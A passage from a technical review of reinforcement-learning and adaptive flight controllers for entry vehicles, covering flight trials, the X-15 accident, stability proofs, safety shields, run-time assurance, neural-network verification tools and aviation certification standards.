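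Meeting the specification was a fairly loose standard. The specification required the controller to follow pitch and roll rates but set no numerical limit on the error, and the first trial counted as a success despite an oscillating response. The team did not test the requirements for rise time, overshoot, turbulence, engine failure or handling qualities.

The controller also handled only one axis at a time, while the other surfaces stayed at their trimmed positions. Its commands came from a computer rather than a pilot, so the flights did not test for a well-known danger with adaptive systems, in which the pilot and the controller both react to the same motion and make it worse.

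### Wrong signs and frozen parameters

In two of the pitch trials, the controller learned the wrong sign for G. Suppose moving the elevator by 1° lowers the pitch rate by 0.5° per second, so G = −0.5. With one state and no penalty on effort, a pitch rate 1° per second too high requires an elevator correction of −1/G, or +2°. If the controller estimates G as +0.5, it moves the elevator by −2° and doubles the error. On the Citation, the controller first commanded the elevator in the wrong direction, and the aircraft left its normal flight condition.

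Konatala and colleagues suspect noise and delays in the sensors. At 1,000 updates a second, the changes the model is fitted to are tiny. If an aircraft's pitch rate is changing by 1° per second every second, it changes by only 0.001° per second between updates. The angle-of-attack signal also arrived about 100 milliseconds (100 updates) late, while the elevator position arrived in less than one millisecond.

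The suggested fixes are to run the model more slowly or to penalise estimates with the wrong sign. The second seems sensible, since engineers already know which way an elevator pitches the aircraft. It would slightly weaken the claim that the controller needs no prior knowledge of the aircraft, but preventing it from pitching the wrong way matters more.

The roll trials failed for a different reason. Without control inputs, the Citation slowly rolls away from level flight, and in the two 2022 trials the preset aileron movements pushed it off level before the controller had finished learning. The team switched to symmetrical movements and shortened the learning phases. In the next roll trial, the aircraft stayed level at first, but the controller settled on a control law too early and then steered it away from level.

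Continuous learning worked three trials later on the same day. The estimates of G were still poor, but the controller could compensate for them because its parameters were no longer frozen. An entry vehicle might not tolerate the initial phase. At 7 km/s it covers 140 km in 20 seconds, and an unstable vehicle could tumble before the controller takes over.

### Changes to the aircraft

The pilots tested whether the controller could adapt by lowering the landing gear or extending the flaps, as a mild substitute for damage. In August 2023 they did this before engaging the controller, so it learned the altered aircraft from the beginning. It followed the commands in every configuration, though its response oscillated slightly with the flaps at 40°.

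Konatala and colleagues also compared what the controller had learned in each configuration. The matrix P differed most between the normal aircraft and the one with 40° of flap, which suggests that the control law adapted. However, each altered configuration had only one trial, and estimates of G varied so much that they were hard to compare.

The December trials were a better test because the aircraft's configuration changed in flight. The controller handled changes in landing gear position and, in three trials, flaps extending to 15° and retracting. It failed both times the flaps extended further, to 40°. Konatala and colleagues mark the adaptability requirement as met and don't discuss the cause of the two failures. The results suggest that the controller can adapt to moderate changes, but they give little reason to trust it after a sudden failure.

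The range of flight conditions was also small. In the first 21 trials, the aircraft flew at 91 to 106 m/s, about Mach 0.3, and at altitudes of 2,000 to 3,650 m. In a standard atmosphere, that gives a dynamic pressure of about 3.8 to 5.2 kPa, whereas the dynamic pressure on an entry vehicle starts near zero and may reach 16 kPa.

The controller's state didn't include airspeed or altitude, and tracking got worse at lower speeds in simulation. The team therefore made the weight Q depend on dynamic pressure. This is a form of gain scheduling, which adaptive control is partly meant to replace.

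### Clearing an unproven controller

The pilots could let the controller fly because the aircraft's safety did not depend on it. Delft obtained approval for the experimental fly-by-wire system in 2012 without submitting any control software. In 't Veld, Mulder and Looye (2018) describe the approval in *Flight Tests on fault-tolerant autopilot control laws in laboratory aircraft Citation II*.

The system uses the aircraft's autopilot motors, which drive the control cables through friction clutches. The normal control columns remain in place, so a pilot can overpower the clutches or disconnect the motors and fly by hand. Roll, pitch and yaw each have a switch, and a fourth switch gives the experimental computer control of the selected channels.

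The main certification concern was what would happen if the software commanded the worst possible movement. Simulations indicated that this was full deflection on all three channels at once, with the nose going down and roll and yaw in the same direction. Test flights then showed that pilots could recover from simultaneous full deflections in every configuration and throughout the permitted range of speeds and altitudes.

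The team still checked the learning controller extensively. In simulation, a search program varied the aircraft's balance, inertia and aerodynamics to find the combination that gave the worst tracking, and the engineers tuned the controller against that combination. On the ground, they moved the airflow vanes by hand to see whether the control surfaces responded in the right direction. Weiser, Milz and colleagues (2024) state as a basic rule in *Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft* that the final software must go through the full ground test before it flies.

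A parked aircraft doesn't pitch when its elevator moves, so the ground test could not show what the controller would learn. The team had planned to connect the flight computer to a simulated aircraft, but the model wasn't available in a suitable form. The team therefore introduced the parts one by one in flight, starting with identification alone, then adding control-law training, and finally testing how well the controller followed commands.

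During the trials, engineers in the cabin used one laptop to engage, disengage and reset the controller. They used another to compare the aircraft's motion with the controller's predictions, so they could step in if the model deteriorated. Delft's staff oversaw piloting and safety.

The X-62A, a modified F-16 operated by the US Air Force Test Pilot School, was built to test experimental control laws and has flown with machine-learned controllers. According to the US research agency DARPA, the team made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could disengage the learned software, and the X-62A's safety system can also return control to the pilot when the aircraft exceeds set limits.

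Both programmes could revise their software quickly because a safety pilot and a trusted control system were ready to take over. This is good practice for research, but a safe flight under these conditions is not evidence that the learned controller would have been safe alone. An uncrewed entry vehicle would need run-time assurance in place of the safety pilot, and the vehicle may have no safe condition to return to.

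### Was there a conventional controller to beat?

Konatala and colleagues report no flights in which a conventional control law followed the same commands as iADP. Such a comparison would have been fairly easy. According to Weiser and colleagues, the software for the August 2023 flights also included conventional control laws, and engineers could test several functions in one flight without reloading it. A roll trial took about 140 seconds, so repeating a few with another controller would have added only minutes.

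Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) is the natural alternative to learned controllers. It measures the aircraft's angular acceleration and the positions of the control surfaces, then calculates how much further the surfaces must move. It needs little modelling beyond the effectiveness of those surfaces, so it can also cope with changes to the aircraft.

Delft and DLR had flown INDI on the Citation in February 2017, alongside an older form of dynamic inversion that relies on a full aircraft model. *Design and flight testing of incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion based control laws* concludes from these flights that INDI clearly outperformed the older method, but in 't Veld and colleagues found that the two performed similarly. Even a flight comparison can be ambiguous unless the researchers agree beforehand on what to measure.

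*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes a network that learned attitude control in simulation and then flew a small fixed-wing drone without further training. It performed about as well as ArduPlane, a widely used autopilot with conventional feedback loops. Simulating delays in the control surfaces was crucial to making the network work on the real drone.

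### Balloons over the Pacific

The strongest real-world comparison involves a much slower vehicle, the high-altitude balloon. Loon, owned by Alphabet, used these balloons to provide internet access. They have no propellers for steering, so they move up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. Each balloon has to stay near its ground station with incomplete knowledge of the winds.

*Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained in simulation to choose every few minutes whether a balloon should rise, descend or hold its altitude. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, the network kept its balloons within 50 km of the station 79% of the time, against 72% for Loon's existing algorithm, and used less power to change altitude.

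Loon had developed the baseline controller for its own operations, so it was a serious baseline. Both controllers also flew in real winds, so the network's results could not have come merely from exploiting a simulator. But the task suits learning unusually well. A balloon has hours to recover from a poor decision and usually loses only some time out of range, whereas an entry vehicle gets one attempt lasting minutes.

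Alphabet closed Loon in January 2021, ending the chance of a longer operational record. Google researchers later released a simulator, the Balloon Learning Environment, so others could work on the same problem.

### Drone racing and the choice of objective

Racing drones are closer to entry vehicles in that they fly near their physical limits. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared a network trained by reinforcement learning with two optimal control methods, one that tracked a precomputed minimum-time trajectory and one that followed a path but could adjust its progress along it. The network outperformed both and flew a real drone at up to 108 km/h, with accelerations above 12 g.

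Song and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning did better because it optimised a better objective, rather than because it optimised the same objective more effectively. The classical methods planned a path and then tried to follow it, while the network was rewarded for progress through the gates. When the real drone behaved differently from its model, the network could take another route instead of returning to a planned path.

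This agrees with the entry tests by Gaudet and colleagues, in which even a learned controller did much worse when it had to follow a stored trajectory. It also limits what the racing result proves about classical guidance in general, because a predictor-corrector steers toward the target instead of along a fixed path and so lacks the weakness that the network exploited.

The conditions also favoured learning. The drone flew in a hall where a motion-capture system measured its position accurately, and the researchers could repair the drone after a crash and try again, which is not possible when refining an entry policy.

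Later milestones have mostly been races against people. In 2023 a drone called Swift, using only its own camera and motion sensors, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In April 2025 a team from Delft beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi with a neural network that commanded the motors directly. Both results show that learned control can work outside a simulator at high speed, but beating human pilots does not show that it outperforms classical control.

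### Adaptive controllers with real pilots

Researchers have tested other adaptive controllers under harder conditions than those of the Citation trials. Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that adjusted the control law in flight. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports a slight improvement in pitch under simulated control-surface faults, but also occasional roll oscillations that the pilot's inputs contributed to. The Citation trials could not have revealed this problem because no pilot was steering.

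L1 adaptive control estimates disturbances quickly but filters its corrections so that they don't shake the aircraft. It does not learn from a reward. In 2015 a team tested it on a crewed Learjet at Edwards Air Force Base. The Advanced Controls Research Lab reported that all four landings attempted on one day succeeded, including two with artificial failures switched on. These landings were more demanding than the Citation trials, but the report is a brief update from the developers.

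NASA's Langley Research Center tested a version of the L1 adaptive controller on a small remotely piloted aircraft that the center could deliberately make unstable. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a fully autonomous mode, from which the pilot could switch to a safety mode at any time and fly the aircraft directly.

### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller has also flown at hypersonic speed on the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US military flew from 1959 to 1968. The third aircraft used Honeywell's MH-96, which raised its gains until it detected a small oscillation and then held them near that level. This let it adjust to changes in air density without a stored gain schedule. The MH-96 followed a fixed rule and did not learn from a reward, although Konatala and colleagues call such systems "self-learning".

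On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew the aircraft to about 81 km. During the climb, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the control system. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and Adams appears to have misread an instrument and steered further away. The aircraft re-entered the atmosphere sideways and went into a spin at about Mach 5.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 36 km, upside down and diving. The MH-96 then began to oscillate in pitch, and the oscillation kept it from reducing its gain as the air grew thicker. The motion became more violent until the aircraft broke up at about 20 km, killing Adams.

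The accident board concluded that Adams lost control because he was distracted, misread the instrument and possibly had vertigo. It found that the electrical disturbance had made the control system less effective and added to his workload. The adaptive system therefore contributed to the accident, especially to the failed recovery, but the board did not treat it as the sole cause. It recommended showing the aircraft's heading to controllers on the ground and screening pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

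Much of this doesn't carry over to a learned entry policy. An uncrewed vehicle has no pilot to become disoriented, and a network with frozen weights can't raise its own gains in flight. A controller such as iADP does change in flight, but it measures the positions of the control surfaces, which should help it detect when they fail to follow a command.

Learned controllers can also encounter conditions they were not designed for. The MH-96 worked well when a small oscillation reliably indicated that the gain was too high, but badly when the control surfaces could no longer keep up. The aircraft was lost on its 65th flight. Even if all the earlier flights had been equally demanding, 64 flights without a loss would have shown only that the risk was below about 5% per flight.

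### Hypersonic flight

The entry policies of Gaudet and colleagues, Cadamuro, van Mierlo and the Sun Yat-sen researchers have only simulation results, as do the attitude controllers of Fabisch and colleagues. None of these studies tested a reinforcement learning controller in hypersonic flight. The X-15 flew at hypersonic speed without a learned controller, and the Citation flew with a reinforcement learning controller at about Mach 0.3.

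The ReFEx flight will use DLR's classical guidance, so it will not close this gap. Engineers could learn a little more by running Cadamuro's network on board and recording its commands without connecting it to the controls. They could then check its computing time and its response to real sensor data. They still wouldn't know where those commands would have taken the vehicle, because each command would have changed the sensor data the network received next.

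## Mathematical guarantees and run-time protection

A proof can show that a controller keeps a vehicle within its limits from every starting state in some set, which rules out failures that 5,000 random flights might miss. But the proof applies only to vehicles that meet its assumptions, and mathematics alone can't show that a real vehicle does. Most of the proofs available for learned flight controllers cover a known model near one flight condition, or a few seconds of flight.

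### Stability margins and Lyapunov functions

Engineers designing a classical attitude controller usually start with a linear model of the vehicle at one flight condition and calculate two margins from it. The gain margin is the factor by which the vehicle's response to its controls can exceed the model before the loop becomes unstable. With a gain margin of two, the flaps could be almost twice as effective as expected. The phase margin is the extra phase lag the loop can tolerate at the frequency where its gain falls to one. If that frequency is 2 radians per second, a phase margin of 60° (1.05 radians) allows about half a second of extra delay.

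An LQR designed for steady flight has guaranteed stability margins. The vehicle stays stable if the response to any one control falls to half its modelled value or rises without limit, and the phase margin is at least 60°. These guarantees hold only if the vehicle is linear and the controller measures every state. An unmodelled slow actuator can remove much of the margin.

A Lyapunov function can extend the argument to nonlinear motion. It is a quantity V, somewhat like energy, that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. Controller design uses a version called a *control Lyapunov function*, and *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual conditions. V must lie between two fixed multiples of the squared distance from the desired state, and some available command must make dV/dt ≤ −αV for a positive α. If the controller always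 gives such a command, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt) and the vehicle converges to the desired state.

For example, suppose an error x changes as dx/dt = −x + x³. With V = x²,

dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative only while x is between −1 and 1. An error of 0.9 dies out and an error of 1.1 grows. The linear model, dx/dt = −x, would wrongly suggest that every error dies out. A stability proof based on a linear model is therefore local, and a tester needs to know how large the safe region is.

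### Why these tools are harder to apply to a network

A classical feedback law has one gain matrix to analyse at each flight condition, but a neural network's effective gain, the slope of its output with respect to its input, changes from state to state. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, with a different gain in each piece. Two layers of 64 units allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of active and inactive units, although far fewer occur in practice. An engineer can calculate stability margins at any chosen state, but they may not hold in the next piece.

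Lyapunov functions can be found for neural networks, and *Hyperlyve* (2026) addresses exact stability certification for deep ReLU networks. Adding the Lyapunov condition to the training objective is easier but weaker. "Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning" uses this approach and acknowledges that it does not explicitly enforce convergence.

Another option is to let a classical controller provide the stability and limit what the network can add. *Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (2026) uses a Lyapunov-based controller to stabilise a laboratory device that rotates about one axis, and adds a learned term to compensate for disturbances. The paper proves that the tracking error is bounded, assuming the learned term's output is bounded.

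If the error x follows dx/dt = −2x + d, a bound on the uncorrected disturbance d also bounds the error that remains. When the magnitude of d never exceeds 0.1, the error settles within 0.05, however badly the network has learned. Clipping the network's output limits its contribution to d, but if the clip lets d reach 10, the error is guaranteed only to settle within 5, and that guarantee may be useless. The additive hybrids of Fabisch and colleagues would need this kind of calculation.

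None of these methods gives a complete proof for entry guidance, even classical entry guidance. Margins and Lyapunov functions usually show that a vehicle returns to a steady state, which is a reasonable goal for the inner loop. But an entry vehicle has no steady state to return to, and its guidance has to bring the vehicle to a particular place within a set time without exceeding any limits on the way.

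### Reinforcement learning with a convergence proof

Some reinforcement-learning methods have convergence and stability proofs. Wallace and Si (2023), in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on a model of a hypersonic vehicle cruising at Mach 15 and an altitude of about 33.5 km. The vehicle is unstable in pitch, and an uncorrected error doubles in about a second. The vehicle also sinks briefly when the elevator pitches it up, which limits how aggressively a controller can act.

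The method learns an LQR from flight data. It builds on a 1968 algorithm by Kleinman, which starts with any stabilising gain K₀ and repeats two steps:

1. Calculate the matrix P_i that gives the total future cost of using gain K_i, from (A − BK_i)ᵀP_i + P_i(A − BK_i) + K_iᵀRK_i + Q = 0.
2. Set the next gain to K_{i+1} = R⁻¹BᵀP_i.

Kleinman proved that if the starting gain stabilises the linear system, every later gain does too, the cost never rises, and the gains converge to the optimal LQR gain. The algorithm can therefore improve a working controller, but it isn't guaranteed to find one from scratch. With one state and A = B = Q = R = 1, a starting gain of 3 leads to 2.5, then 2.417, then 2.414, which is the optimum to three decimal places. A starting gain of 0.5 doesn't stabilise the system, and the first step gives a meaningless cost of −1.25.

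Kleinman's first step needs the matrix A, which describes how the vehicle moves without control inputs. Wallace and Si instead estimate P_i from recorded flight data. Over any interval, the change in xᵀP_i x must match the cost incurred, after a correction for the commands flown, so each interval gives one equation. The flight-path controller has four states, so P_i has ten unknown entries, which Wallace and Si estimated from 25 intervals of 2 seconds. The vehicle flies with K₀ throughout, and the algorithm reuses the same data for every update, so the vehicle never has to fly with a partly trained controller.

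Their theorem shows that this procedure produces exactly the same gains as Kleinman's algorithm under several conditions. The starting controller must be stabilising, and the data must be varied enough to determine every entry in P_i. The designer must also know how the controls affect the vehicle, which would rule out the failure in two of the Citation's pitch trials, where the controller learned the wrong sign for the elevator. For a nonlinear vehicle, the designer must also know the difference between its true motion and the linear model. In practice, Wallace and Si take this difference from a nominal model, so the theorem no longer guarantees the exact optimum when that model is wrong.

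The simulation tested this case by reducing the vehicle's lift without giving the algorithm this information. The table shows the response to a commanded 1° change in flight-path angle.

| Lift below the model by | Controller | Time to settle within 1% | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Original LQR | 9.97 s | 7.11% |
| 10% | Learned | 9.33 s | 5.26% |
| 10% | LQR designed with the true lift | 9.16 s | 5.12% |
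| 25% | Original LQR | 16.75 s | 12.41% |
| 25% | Learned | 10.28 s | 7.98% |
| 25% | LQR designed with the true lift | 10.01 s | 7.59% |

In simulation, the learned controller recovered most of the lost performance, especially with the larger error. This is good evidence that the method tolerates a wrong model, but it isn't part of the proof. The comparison used a fixed LQR as the baseline and didn't include a conventional adaptive controller.

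### When the assumptions barely hold

An assumption that holds mathematically can still fail in numerical calculations. Wallace and Si used the condition number to measure how well the data determined P_i. This number is roughly the largest factor by which relative errors in the data can grow in the answer. An earlier method, integral reinforcement learning, had a condition number of up to 5 × 10¹⁷ on the same vehicle. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so none of the answer was reliable. The vehicle became unstable at the first update, whatever settings they chose.

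The cause was a lack of variety in the data. Learning requires the vehicle to move in varied ways, but a good controller suppresses unplanned motion. In the flight-path loop, the controller weakened any test signal added to the elevator command by a factor of at least 18. Wallace and Si therefore also commanded changes in speed and flight-path angle, which the controller follows. *A New, Physics-Informed Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Performance Guarantees* (Wallace and Si, 2024) also uses commanded changes to explore. An entry vehicle could explore this way only as far as its energy and heating margins allow.

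Wallace and Si also split the problem into separate loops for speed and flight path, which cut the largest condition number to about 4,800. *Modulation-Enhanced Excitation for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Symmetric Kronecker Products* (Wallace and Si, 2023) rescaled the states and reduced it from 5,518 to 220. Even at 220, a 0.1% error in the data could in the worst case become a 22% error in the answer.

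Splitting the loops weakens the guarantee, because the theorem then covers each loop separately, and two loops that are stable alone can be unstable together. For example, if dx/dt = −x + 2y and dy/dt = −y + 2x, each variable decays to zero when the other is held at zero, but both grow if they start equal and nonzero. Wallace and Si rely on weak coupling between the two loops. A version that learns both loops at once has a theorem for the whole linearised vehicle, but its condition number was about 880,000.

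Wallace and Si (2025), in *Integral Performance Approximation for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control*, extend the approach to nonlinear policies. They prove that every policy in the sequence stabilises the nonlinear vehicle near its cruise condition and keeps the LQR's margins. They limit the loop's complementary sensitivity, which measures how strongly the loop passes on commands and sensor noise, to 2 decibels, a factor of 1.26. This looks like a mistake because standard LQR theory gives a factor of 2, or about 6 decibels, and engineers should use that looser figure.

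The same paper criticises several earlier stability proofs for learned hypersonic controllers. Those proofs need several complicated inequalities to hold at once throughout the flight, but give the designer no way to ensure that they do. Such a theorem is weak evidence until someone checks its inequalities for the vehicle in question. Wallace and Si's guarantees have conditions that are easier to check, but they cover only small departures from steady cruise and include no limits on heating or load.

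### Removing unsafe commands before flight

A shield restricts the commands a learning algorithm can choose without changing the algorithm itself. Rastgoftar built one for a simulated hypersonic vehicle with an air-breathing engine. The method divides the vehicle's possible states into cells and calculates where each command would take the vehicle from each cell. It deletes every command that breaks a limit in one step, then every command that leads to a cell with no commands left. It repeats the second deletion until nothing changes.

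Consider a vehicle with four cells and two commands, where "fails" means that the vehicle breaks a limit.

| Cell | More lift leads to | Less lift leads to | Left after pass 1 | Left after pass 2 | Left after pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: high, shallow | A | B | Both | Both | Both |
| B: middle, shallow | A | C | Both | Both | More lift |
| C: middle, steep | D | Fails | More lift | None | None |
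| D: low, steep | Fails | Fails | None | None | None |

The first pass removes the three commands that fail immediately, which leaves D with no permitted commands. The second removes the command that leads from C to D, and the third removes the command that leads from B to C. A fourth pass changes nothing. A vehicle that starts in A or B then always has a permitted command, and every permitted command keeps it in A or B.

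A shield that checked only one step ahead would stop after the first pass. It would let the vehicle go from B to C, where the only remaining command leads to D and certain failure. Repeated passes remove such dead ends before the vehicle can enter them.

Rastgoftar divided the range of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass into about 10,000 cells. The vehicle had 20 commands, each combining one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings. A shield deleted commands that would break hard limits on dynamic pressure, load, heating rate or Mach number. Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, then filled in a table with the estimated future reward of each remaining command in each cell. The update also ignored deleted commands when estimating future reward, so no estimate relied on an outcome that the shield would prevent.

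Rastgoftar reports one simulated flight. The vehicle's flight-path angle started outside the preferred range and returned to it, and the vehicle settled towards the intended cruise at 35 km and 2,500 m/s without breaking any hard limits. Rastgoftar did not simulate the same case without the shield or with a classical controller, so the results don't show how much the shield helped or how much it reduced performance.

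### From cells to continuous flight

The guarantee holds for the gridded model, in which Rastgoftar checks each command from one representative point per cell. A real vehicle can be anywhere in the cell. The grid has ten thousand cells over four variables, or about ten divisions per variable. If a cell were 3 km tall, the air at its bottom would be about 24% denser than at its centre. At the same speed, a command that brings dynamic pressure to 90% of its limit when the vehicle starts at the centre could bring it to about 112% when the vehicle starts at the bottom.

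A grid can also hide slow changes. If each step burns 5 kg of fuel and each cell covers 500 kg of mass, a step checked from the centre of a cell always ends in the same cell. The vehicle therefore never runs out of fuel in the gridded model.

To extend the guarantee to continuous flight, the calculation would have to start from the whole cell. For each command, it would find a region containing every state the vehicle could reach from anywhere in the cell, for every density, lift and sensor error within stated bounds. It would keep the command only if that entire region lay within the limits and in cells that still had commands. It would also have to cover the time between steps. A vehicle that started in a cell that still had commands would then always reach another such cell, provided the real errors stayed within the assumed bounds.

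Larger regions cause more commands to be deleted, and on a coarse grid none might be left. Halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 16 for four variables and by 64 for the six in a three-degree-of-freedom entry model. Rastgoftar leaves uncertainty and larger models for future work.

An entry vehicle also can't stay in a safe set of cells indefinitely, because it is always losing energy. The calculation would have to work backwards from acceptable end states, such as the conditions for opening a parachute, and keep only the commands that still let the vehicle reach them.

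### Switching to a backup in flight

Run-time assurance does part of this calculation during the flight instead of beforehand. A monitor tracks the vehicle and switches control to a trusted backup when the vehicle is about to break a limit. This resembles the Simplex architecture, a 1998 design for safely upgrading control software while it runs, cited in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025).

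The best-known example in aviation is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path of one recovery manoeuvre, a roll upright and a pull-up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system takes over, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

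The timing depends on how much height the recovery uses. An aircraft diving at 30° and 250 m/s descends 125 m during a one-second roll. In a 5 g pull-up, about 1 g supports the aircraft's weight and the other 4 g curves its path upward, so levelling off uses about another 210 m. The system must therefore act at least 340 m above the highest ground ahead, plus a margin for errors in the map and the measurements.

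The monitor works regardless of how the pilot chooses commands, so it could work the same way with a neural network. Engineers would have to show that the backup can recover from every state the vehicle could reach before the next check. They could do this without analysing the network, but they would still have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup.

### The difficulty of a backup during entry

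A spacecraft's backup must complete the entry, because the spacecraft can postpone its return while it is in orbit but can't stop and try again once it has entered the atmosphere. An F-16 can use its engine to climb away after a recovery, and the Citation's pilots could disconnect the learning controller and fly home.

A vehicle can lose the ability to reach its target, even under a backup controller, without breaking any limit. By a standard approximation for a steady glide, a vehicle with a lift-to-drag ratio of 1 can travel about 1,700 km from a speed of 5 km/s, but only about 500 km from 3 km/s. Suppose such a vehicle is 1,600 km from its target at 5 km/s. If a learned policy brakes too hard and slows it to 3 km/s with 700 km left, no backup controller can get it to the target. If heating, pressure and load stayed within their limits throughout, a monitor that checked only those limits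 would not have intervened.

An entry monitor must therefore check whether the backup could still reach an acceptable end point. A predictor-corrector is a natural choice because it already simulates the rest of the flight. The computer could run it alongside the network and switch to it when the predicted miss, with an allowance for dispersions, approached the tolerance.

With this arrangement, the flight computer would still have to run the classical prediction, so the network would save no computing time. The monitor would also stop the network from entering states that the network could handle but the backup could not. If the onboard model overestimated lift, the prediction would be wrong and the monitor might switch too late. The backup can also fail, as the classical controller sometimes did in the tests by Fabisch and colleagues, so engineers have to test it in the conditions that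 would trigger it.

### Following every possible flight at once

Reachability analysis tries to prove that a network is safe before flight. Instead of simulating one starting state, it follows a whole set of them:

1. Calculate bounds on the network's commands over the set.
2. Use those bounds and the equations of motion to find a region that contains every possible next state.
3. Check that region against the limits, then use it as the starting set for the next step.

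If every region stays within the limits, no modeled flight from the starting set can break them. But the regions usually include states that the vehicle can't reach, so a region that crosses a limit doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe. *POLAR-Express* (2023) therefore separates properties that a tool proves or disproves from cases where the region is too large for the tool to do either.

Calculated regions can grow quickly when a tool doesn't account for how the command depends on the state. Suppose the controller gives u = −0.5x and the next state is x + u. If x starts between 1 and 2, the next state is between 0.5 and 1. A tool that bounds u separately uses the range −1 to −0.5 for every x, so it calculates a next state between 0 and 1.5. The true range halves in width at every step while the calculated range grows by half, so after ten steps their widths are about 0.001 and 58.

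Better tools keep track of the dependence. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) place linear upper and lower bounds on both the network and the vehicle's motion, then carry both sets of bounds together through several steps. When the resulting bounds are too loose, their tool, CLIPPER, divides the set of states into smaller pieces and checks each one.

### What current tools can verify

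Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on benchmarks from a 2025 competition. Four of the benchmarks involve aircraft or spacecraft.

| Benchmark | State variables | Units in the hidden layers | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 6 | 64, 64, 64 | 30 steps, 3 s | Three tools proved the property, the fastest in 2.4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | 20 steps, 2 s | The property is false; two tools calculated the regions, the faster in 14.6 s |
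| Quadrotor | 12 | 64, 64, 64 | 50 steps, 5 s | No tool succeeded |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 256, 256 | 40 steps, 40 s | No tool succeeded |

Across the 12 benchmark problems, CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties. One problem involved a simple wheeled vehicle whose controller had a single layer of 500 units and ran for 50 steps. During the first pass, only seven of those units could be either active or inactive within the calculated regions. Akinwande and colleagues found that most of the looseness came from the equations of motion.

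This suggests that network size isn't the main obstacle for entry guidance. Many entry policies are no larger than the benchmark networks, but a 25-minute entry can need 600 commands, 12 times as many as the longest benchmark here. Entry also involves nonlinear aerodynamics and uncertain air density. The airplane benchmark is much simpler, with its mass, gravity and three main moments of inertia all set to 1.

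The size of the starting set matters as much as the number of steps. The docking problem that no tool could solve starts anywhere in a square 36 m across, with a range of velocities. "POLAR-Express" used a docking problem three times as long, but its starting square was 2 m across and the velocity was fixed. Verifying a flight from a very small starting set may be little more informative than simulating it.

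These comparisons also replace continuous motion with steps, usually of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, during which the rate of change stays constant. A proof for the stepped model doesn't necessarily apply to the original equations. Akinwande and colleagues point out that a tool's performance on one version of the problem may not carry over to the other.

Verifying a network by itself is easier than verifying it together with the vehicle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a controller for steering an aircraft along a taxiway. The task is to prove that the controller's output stays within a stated distance of that of a simpler piecewise-linear model. This doesn't establish that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, but engineers could treat the proven distance as a bounded disturbance and use classical analysis to find how far the aircraft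 might drift.

The same approach would suit a network that adds a small correction to a classical law. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) studies such a design, in which an LQR controls a docking spacecraft and a network adds to its commands. For entry, proving a bound on the correction is probably more realistic at present than producing a proof that covers the whole flight.

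Policies with memory are harder to verify because the starting set must include every possible memory state as well as every vehicle state. The attention network that Carradori and colleagues trained for rocket landing could use 250 earlier commands and rewards, so a verification tool would have to carry bounds on all of them from one step to the next.

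## What regulators require and where learned controllers fall short

Aviation authorities require developers of flight software to show how each hazard led to a requirement, and how each requirement led to tested code. Success in 97% of simulated flights would not replace this evidence. With a trained policy, several of these links break. By late 2026, neither the European nor the US authority had finished rules for reinforcement learning. But most entry vehicles fly under a re-entry licence or a space agency's own rules, which call for different evidence.

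### From a hazard to a line of code

For a civil aircraft, the process starts with ARP4754B, guidelines from the standards body SAE International for developing aircraft systems. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed or malfunctioned, and grade the worst outcome. The grade sets a development assurance level (DAL) from A to E, where E means no effect on safety. Software developers then follow DO-178C, which has more objectives at the higher levels.

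| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No set amount |

The probability limits apply to the whole system, including hardware that wears out. DO-178C does not assign software a failure rate, because a software error is a design mistake and nobody could measure a rate of one in a billion by testing. Developers instead show that they followed a process strict enough for the software's assigned level. This puts learned controllers at a disadvantage, because most of their evidence consists of failure rates.

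To certify the rule that made Curiosity reverse its bank, a developer would write a high-level requirement that the vehicle shall reverse its bank when the sideways error exceeds the threshold for its speed. Low-level requirements would specify the table of thresholds, how to interpolate between entries, and how to compare the error with the threshold. A few lines of code would implement each low-level requirement. Reviewers would then check that every requirement has code and that every line of code has a requirement that explains it.

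Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercise. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that shouldn't be there.

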